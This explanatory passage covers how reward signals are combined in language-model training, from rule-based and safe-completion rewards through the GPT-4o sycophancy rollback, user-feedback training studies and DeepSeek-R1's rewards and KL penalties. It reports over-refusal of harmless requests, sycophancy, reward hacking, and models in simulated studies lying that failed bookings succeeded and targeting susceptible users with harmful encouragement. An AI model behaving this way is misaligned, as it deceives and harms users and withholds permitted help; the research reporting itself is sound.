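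An earlier version of that model had refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its safety data came with a refusal that annotators had rated badly, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Although the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, it was enough to make the policy refuse harmless requests. The researchers fixed this by adding a badly rated refusal for each harmless prompt.

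Rules can also correct an overcautious reward model. When the researchers added rule-based rewards to the repaired reward model and trained a medium-sized policy, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 75% to 92%, but the share of responses without disallowed content fell from 99% to 96%.

The grader has to be accurate, however. With the largest grader, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in less than 2% of comparisons, both for harmless requests and for requests that call for a hard refusal. With the smallest grader, the rates were 33% for harmless requests and 5% for hard refusals. The difference between those two rates probably explains why policies trained with smaller graders refused too often while remaining about as safe.

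### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rule-based rewards still require a decision about each prompt, because the rules for a request that should be refused differ from those for a harmless one. That decision is difficult for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that a model's response can depend on how such a request is worded. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse unsafe requests, two differently worded requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model gave a full answer with component values when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began with "Tell me how to".

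Safe-completion training scores what the response contains. Under OpenAI's rewritten policy on illicit behaviour, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can therefore answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview but no operational detail. Intent still matters, but only when a user states a wish to do harm. The model should then refuse, even if the information itself would be allowed.

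Before RL, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During RL, two reward models score each response. The safety score s is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The reward is the product:

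total reward = h · s.

GPT-5 gave no component values in reply to the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

### A sum and a product on the same three responses

The table scores three possible responses to the question about car thieves. The values of h and s are invented.

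| Response | h | s | Sum, h + 0.3s | Sum, h + 2s | Product, h · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Broad overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.3 on safety, the instructions score highest because their extra helpfulness outweighs the safety failure. The overview comes first only if the weight is above 0.4, and the bare refusal beats the instructions only if it is above 0.9. Doubling every helpfulness score would double both thresholds. The product ranks the overview first whatever the scale of h, and the instructions score zero however helpful they are.

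When both scores lie between 0 and 1, a sum that gives safety any weight above 1 also ranks every fully safe response above every response with a safety score of 0. But scores from a reward model trained on comparisons are unbounded, so an unusually high one can outweigh any fixed safety term. If two responses both have a safety score of 0, a sum still gives the more helpful one a higher reward, while the product gives both a reward of 0.

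### What the product gives up

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from offsetting a safety failure only when the safety score is exactly zero. If the safety model gave the instructions 0.7, they would earn a reward of 0.7 and beat the overview. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the safety model grades partial violations.

Multiplying the scores also limits how much a violation can reduce the reward. Suppose the policy can write a detailed answer with h = 1 that the safety model will score either 1 or 0. Under the product, this answer earns more on average than the overview if it has more than a 60% chance of a safety score of 1, so training can favour an answer with a nearly 40% chance of a severe violation. With the sum h + 2s, the chance of a safety score of 1 has to be above 80%, and with h + 10s, above 96%. A developer can make a sum stricter by raising the weight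 on safety, or let training raise it, as with the multiplier λ in the first section, but the plain product has no such weight.

A completely unhelpful refusal earns zero reward, the same as a dangerous answer. If the policy produced only these two kinds of response to a prompt, the reward would not steer it toward the refusal. The method therefore depends on indirect helpfulness, which lets a good refusal earn a reward.

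Finally, multiplying the scores requires that zero mean no helpfulness or no safety, but a reward model trained on comparisons can give negative scores. If a response had a helpfulness score of −1, multiplying it by a safety score of 1 would give −1, while a safety score of 0 would give 0, so the unsafe version would get the higher reward. OpenAI's earlier method avoided this problem because it added its safety term to an ordinary reward model's score.

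### Fewer severe failures and more useful refusals

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training. A language model graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

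In the controlled experiment, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour:

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
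|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment, the model trained with safe completions failed slightly more often on malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor.

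The grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, for safe responses only. Average scores rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones. Under the grader's instructions, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so much of the gain probably came from better refusals. Some legitimate users may also have benefited, because the classifier tended to label doubtful prompts as malicious.

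These results support safe-completion training as a whole. The controlled experiment changed both the example responses and the reward. Yuan and colleagues also report no run that added the same two scores instead of multiplying them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from multiplication.

### Over-refusal in OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes biology tests of several GPT-5 series models, run without the additional filters that protect the deployed products. Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model.

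| Biology prompts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe responses | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use: safe responses | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless: not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the safest of these models but refused 30% of the harmless requests. Sol refused only 1% but was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on all three measures, so improving one does not always worsen another. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data near the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, where earlier models had been weak.

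In August, an updated Sol reached 95.4% on severe-risk prompts and 94.5% on dual-use ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The updated table leaves out the row for harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether over-refusal rose again.

An outside evaluation also found few needless refusals but less favourable safety results. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol responded correctly to 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models, with additional safeguards, refused more than 90%. The prompts differed from OpenAI's, and a test that counts refusals may also lower the score of a model that gives a harmless partial answer, which safe-completion training encourages.

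In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still used the term "safe completion". Its main measure on difficult prompts is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. This does not necessarily mean that training still multiplies two scores. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and helps more with legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgemental caveats. The company also trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the balance between safety and helpfulness now depends partly on the user.

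## User feedback as an extra reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike rule-based rewards and safe completions, which score responses against a policy the developer wrote, this reward depended on users' own standards. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

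### The release and the rollback

The timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the problem, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

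Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI admits had not been a primary focus.

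### What OpenAI reported and what it inferred

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI states that one of them was an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Others involved fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use information it has about a user.

OpenAI is more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

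Neither account gives the weights on the reward signals, the KL settings, or results from training runs that left out one change at a time (ablations). OpenAI also does not identify the primary reward signal or explain how training combined it with the others, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. It is also unclear whether that data was new, because OpenAI describes such feedback as a regular part of its training. The April update may have introduced a new way of using it.

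### A reversed ranking with the old weight unchanged

New reward terms can overwhelm an old one even if its weight stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. The primary reward model gives the candid response 2.0 and the flattering one 1.2. The developer adds a second model's prediction of the chance of a thumbs-up, with a weight of 1. This prediction is 0.4 for the candid response and 0.9 for the flattering one. Separately, a change to memory lets the model tailor its praise to the user, which raises the flattering response's primary score by 0.4.

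The last column gives the share of flattering responses under the optimal policy from the first section, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that flatters 20% of the time.

| Training | Candid response | Flattering response | Share flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 2.0 | 1.2 | Under 0.01% |
| With thumbs-up term | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.2% |
| With memory change | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| With both | 2.4 | 2.5 | 40.5% |

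A developer who tested the two changes separately would find little flattery, because the candid response stays ahead each time. Together, the changes put the flattering response ahead by 0.1, even though the primary reward still has a weight of 1 and originally favoured candour by 0.8. To reverse the ranking, the thumbs-up term would need a weight above 1.6 without the memory change, but only above 0.8 with it.

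Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. For the KL-penalised optimum, the share of responses that agree with a user's false belief changes, relative to the reference model, by

p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p₁ and p₀ are the reference model's shares of agreeing and other responses, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) within those two groups, and Z is the normalising constant. Agreement therefore increases only if m₁ exceeds m₀. Because the exponential emphasises the highest scores, a few flattering responses with exceptional rewards can be enough, even if flattery scores lower on average.

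Shapira and colleagues propose the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps it from rising above the reference model's level. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.1 brings the share of flattery back to 20%, which is still far more than under the primary reward alone. A developer updating a deployed model would therefore need a stricter limit, based on the previous release.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

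Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations on fixed datasets, safety checks, and hands-on sessions with expert testers. It then runs an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. The safety checks that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later said this was "the wrong call".

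The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which the new reward trained the model to improve. Good results could therefore reflect overoptimisation. The expert testers' impressions did not depend on user ratings, so they were more informative.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI said it was also revising how it used feedback in training so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

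### What human comparisons reward

Paid annotators also reward agreement to some extent. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression fitted to these labels correctly predicted which response the annotator preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurately as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although annotators also favoured truthful responses.

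No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can magnify a small preference. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.24 points. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts, so typical ones would probably outscore corrections less often.

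Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During RL training, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text according to whether the user liked the text, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. However, when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated these mistakes less often.

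Two later studies also give reasons not to blame preference data alone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets, including Anthropic's, and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, after a later training stage with verified rewards.

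These results do not rule out OpenAI's explanation, because they concern ordinary preference training. None of the three families learned from a reward based on users' reactions to the model's own responses.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with no separate reward to oppose the users' ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using KTO, a method that learns from individual ratings instead of comparisons. Across four settings, users asked for help with a personal problem, a booking, a risky decision or a political question.

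Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, since the simulated users could not see the error. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful.

In the setting about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy benchmarks did not differ from the original model's. A general sycophancy evaluation, like those OpenAI planned to add, could therefore miss sycophancy that affects only a small group of users.

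Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data, perhaps partly because it came from other conversations. The model could behave well in those and still exploit susceptible users. A primary reward that scores the same responses as the user feedback should be a stronger check, but Williams and colleagues did not test one. They did use another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

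The experiment used only simulated user feedback, which the researchers acknowledge is not representative in every setting. The results show what a model can learn from such feedback, but do not estimate how often this happens in deployed products.

### Changing the weight with real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. Users did this for about 0.1% of responses. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

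| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not tried to leave.

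The 9.7% increase is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The percentage changes in helpfulness are hard to interpret because the zero point of a score learned from comparisons is arbitrary. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so the weights, unlike those in the invented example, did not combine three scores for the same response.

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their experiment does not show how the weight affects it. But they found that their model of Love reactions was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses. The Love reward therefore gives little protection against pleasing falsehoods, and other terms in the total reward would have to penalise them. To prevent popular but unhelpful responses from benefiting, they suggest giving the Love reward only to highly helpful responses.

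Another Meta team decided against using such predictions directly as rewards in RL. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and links this bias to the ChatGPT incident.

A reward model had also misled Nie and colleagues. It scored one version of the chat model above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in a live test. Unlike OpenAI's A/B test, this one revealed the problem, although engagement is an imperfect check because flattery might increase it. The researchers now use predicted user reactions only as additional scores for ranking sampled responses, from which they choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

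## Verified answers and a late preference reward: DeepSeek-R1

Most of the rewards in the earlier cases came from networks that imitate someone's judgement, and a policy can exploit their mistakes. It has much less to exploit when a program compares its answers with known solutions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such verified rewards for most of the RL behind R1, a January 2025 model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The company added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last few hundred steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), later revised and extended with a supplement, describes the training. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the same rewards and step counts.

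### Correctness and format alone

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. For each question, the policy wrote 16 responses, which GRPO compared with one another. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, it came from running test cases. The format reward required the policy to put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. The researchers used no reward model because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

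Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, and the responses grew much longer. But the reward did not encourage readable reasoning, and the reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions.

### Which signal acted at which stage

For R1, DeepSeek alternated between supervised fine-tuning and RL. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are its names for the intermediate models.

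| Stage | Signals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | None (imitation) | Dev1 |
| First RL stage | Rule-based rewards, language consistency | Dev2 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | None (imitation) | Dev3 |
| Second RL stage, first 1,300 steps | Rule-based rewards, language consistency | |
| Second RL stage, last 400 steps | The same, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts | R1 |

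About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning problems with correct solutions sampled from the model after the first RL stage. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.

The helpfulness reward model learned from another language model's preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared two responses to the same prompt four times, with their order randomised, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. They trained the safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer.

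Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and responses to it received only that set's score. The reward therefore never required a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety within one response. This split resembles Meta's tag for risky prompts, without the 0.15 threshold.

### The price of a single language

To stop the mixing of languages, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

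language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

The language share was added directly to the total reward, with no separate weight. On a mathematics problem, a correct response in the right format therefore scores at least as high as any incorrect one, because it earns 1 plus its language share, while an incorrect response earns at most 1, all of it from language share.

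The language reward can still have a strong effect, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, and 15 are entirely in English while one contains 4% Chinese words. That response gets the same negative advantage as it would if it were the only wrong answer in the group and language were not scored. On problems that the policy always or never solves, it can learn mainly from the language reward.

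The researchers tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on R1's data. Language consistency gradually declined during RL without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the coding score. The supplement plots these results as curves but doesn't give figures for the drop in coding score. The researchers measured consistency rather than readability, although people plausibly find reasoning in one language easier to follow.

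R1 did not regain all of R1-Zero's reasoning ability. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero solved 88.1% of the problems and R1 solved 78.8%. The language reward may have contributed to the drop, but so may the fine-tuning data, since Dev1 had already fallen to 58.0%.

### How timing replaces a weight

Moskovitz and colleagues gave each reward its own ceiling. DeepSeek gave the preference reward its own training time. An idealised update shows why this can have a similar effect to a weight. Suppose that each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(η·r), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After n steps from the starting policy π₀,

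π_n(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(η·n·r(x,y)).

This is the KL-penalised optimum from the first section with β = 1/(η·n), so doubling the training steps has the same effect as halving β.

If one reward, r₁, acts for n₁ steps and another, r₂, for n₂ steps, the exponent becomes η·(n₁·r₁ + n₂·r₂). The second reward then has a weight of n₂/n₁ relative to the first. With 1,700 steps for correctness and 400 for preference, the weight would be 0.24.

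R1's training was more complicated than this. The two kinds of reward applied to different prompts, so they competed only through the network's shared parameters. The share of general prompts in each batch also mattered. Order matters in a network too, because later training can undo earlier training. This is one reason to put a reward that needs few steps at the end.

GRPO gives another reason to limit the preference reward by using it for fewer steps, which directly reduces how much the policy learns from it. Multiplying a reward model's scores by 2 also doubles their standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, so the advantages stay the same. A weight on the preference reward would therefore have changed only its balance with the format and language rewards on the same prompts.

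### The evidence for stopping early

Guo and colleagues say they kept the preference phase short because more steps with the reward models may lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. As evidence, the supplement plots a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

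The plot is good evidence that long training on this reward can damage reasoning. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because a programming score does not measure helpfulness, and even an accurate helpfulness reward could have reduced coding skill. The paper also does not compare 400 steps with shorter or longer phases, so the best length is unknown.

The final model showed no such damage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
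|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT-4 model prefers the tested model's answers to open-ended requests. The first RL stage, between Dev1 and Dev2, raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had mixed effects on these two benchmarks. The second RL stage, which included the preference reward, raised their scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points. The researchers call this stage's gains in mathematics and code marginal, yet the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than at any earlier stage. The stage's first 1,300 steps, which had no preference reward, may account for much of that increase.

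The Arena-Hard gain probably overstates the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward and the benchmark applied similar criteria. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous answers, are more independent. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with two other models in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking.

### A reference model that follows the policy

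R1-Zero and the first RL stage of R1 both used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. They argue that a policy learning long reasoning over thousands of steps can move far from its starting point, and that updating the reference lets the policy explore while keeping training stable.

The three-response example from the first section shows the effect. Suppose β = 1 and the policy reaches its optimum before each replacement.

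| Period | Harmful answers | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 80.8% | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 92.2% | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The penalty applies only to the distance covered since the last replacement, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total. If the policy reached the optimum in every period, then after k periods it would match the optimum for β/k with the original reference. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contain 26 periods, which would turn a coefficient of 0.001 into about 0.00004. The actual policy surely never reached the optimum within a period, but replacing the reference still weakens the penalty. Safe RLHF also replaced its reference, though only twice.

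R1's first RL stage also loosened PPO's usual limit on each update, letting a response's probability rise to 11 times its previous value before clipping took effect, compared with 1.2 times under the common setting. The researchers found that a low limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

DeepSeek also computed the KL penalty differently from InstructGPT. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses lose more. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token and a coefficient of 0.01, a response of 10,000 tokens would lose 1 point, as much as the reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss instead. DeepSeek suggests that PPO's version may discourage long reasoning.

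### Removing the penalty

Other developers dropped the KL term entirely. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open training system for reasoning models. It argues that preference training should keep a model close to where it started, but a model learning long reasoning may have to move far away, so the restriction is unnecessary. Open-Reasoner-Zero, also open and from 2025, trained without a KL penalty too, and *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing it. *GUI-Libra* (2026) says developers usually drop the penalty for efficiency, since it requires running a second model on every response.

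DeepSeek had also observed that the policy moves far from the reference model, and responded by updating the reference model. This suggests that a fixed penalty would restrict the policy, but not that the restriction would be harmful. DAPO's results don't show whether it would be harmful either. Its 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for a model of the same size trained with DeepSeek's method, and needed half as many steps. Five changes to GRPO raised accuracy from 30% to 50%, but DAPO did not test removing the KL term separately.

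A KL penalty also keeps responses varied, and the DAPO team needed another way to do this. In early runs, responses to the same question became nearly identical. The team traced this partly to clipping, which usually limits the change in a token's probability to 20% per update. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective upper limit. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, which kept responses more varied.

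InstructGPT had done badly with a KL coefficient of 0, but its reward was a learned model, and training against a learned model can always push the policy toward responses that score a little higher. A verified reward can't increase once the answer is correct.

### Distance and forgetting

Moving far from the starting model can also erase other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and measured how much each reduced performance on old ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old tasks stayed almost constant with RL but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

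The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. In a small test with images of digits and clothes, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. For the language models it explained 71%. Changes in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well. Shenfeld and colleagues used KL(π₀ ‖ π), which reverses the arguments of the usual penalty, but in the small test the usual order explained 93%.

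To test whether distance from the small starting model caused the forgetting, they calculated which set of correct labels was closest to that model and fine-tuned it on those. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with RL. RL's advantage seems to come from how close its final model is to the starting one.

A short calculation shows why RL tends to end up nearby. Let p be the starting model's chance of answering a question correctly, and let π₊ be its distribution over correct answers only. For any policy q that is always correct,

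KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₊) − log p.

The closest such policy is π₊, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Suppose the starting model gives three correct solutions with probabilities 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Then π₊ gives them 75%, 20% and 5% of the time and is 0.92 nats from the starting model. A policy that always gives the third solution is equally accurate but 3.91 nats away. Supervised fine-tuning would produce that policy if the examples used the third solution. RL samples from the policy itself, so it mostly reinforces solutions that are already common.

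Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy without any penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, shows that the reward alone does not distinguish between policies that are always correct, and that a KL penalty makes π₊ the target as β approaches zero. The two results are compatible because the first depends on the path that exact training takes, while the second concerns the objective. When training is noisy, a small penalty can still help determine which correct solutions the model keeps.

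*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved the model less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The link between distance and forgetting was weaker, though, with a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger distance did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test models at the largest scale.

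This research gives a reason to watch the distance, but it doesn't show that a penalty is needed, since the RL runs in *RL's Razor* stayed close without one. Much longer runs, such as R1-Zero's, may not stay close. DeepSeek had another safeguard, because it began both supervised stages of R1 from the original base model. It therefore discarded the parameters from the first RL stage and kept only the solutions that stage had produced. In *RL's Razor*, a model fine-tuned on the output of an RL-trained model forgot roughly as little as the RL-trained model had.

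### When the verifier makes mistakes

The case for dropping the KL term is strongest when the verifier is always right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses verifiers that make random errors. Without a KL term, training drives the policy towards giving only right answers or only wrong ones, depending on which kind the verifier is more likely to accept. Adding a KL term makes the policy settle on a mixture of right and wrong answers instead.

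The formula for the optimal policy gives the size of this effect. If the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp((a − b)/β). For example, a model might start out right 60% of the time, with β = 0.1. With a good verifier, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 99.98%, so the penalty barely lowers accuracy. With a bad verifier, which accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 36%, whereas without the penalty it would fall to zero. At DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, it would fall to practically zero even with a fixed reference.

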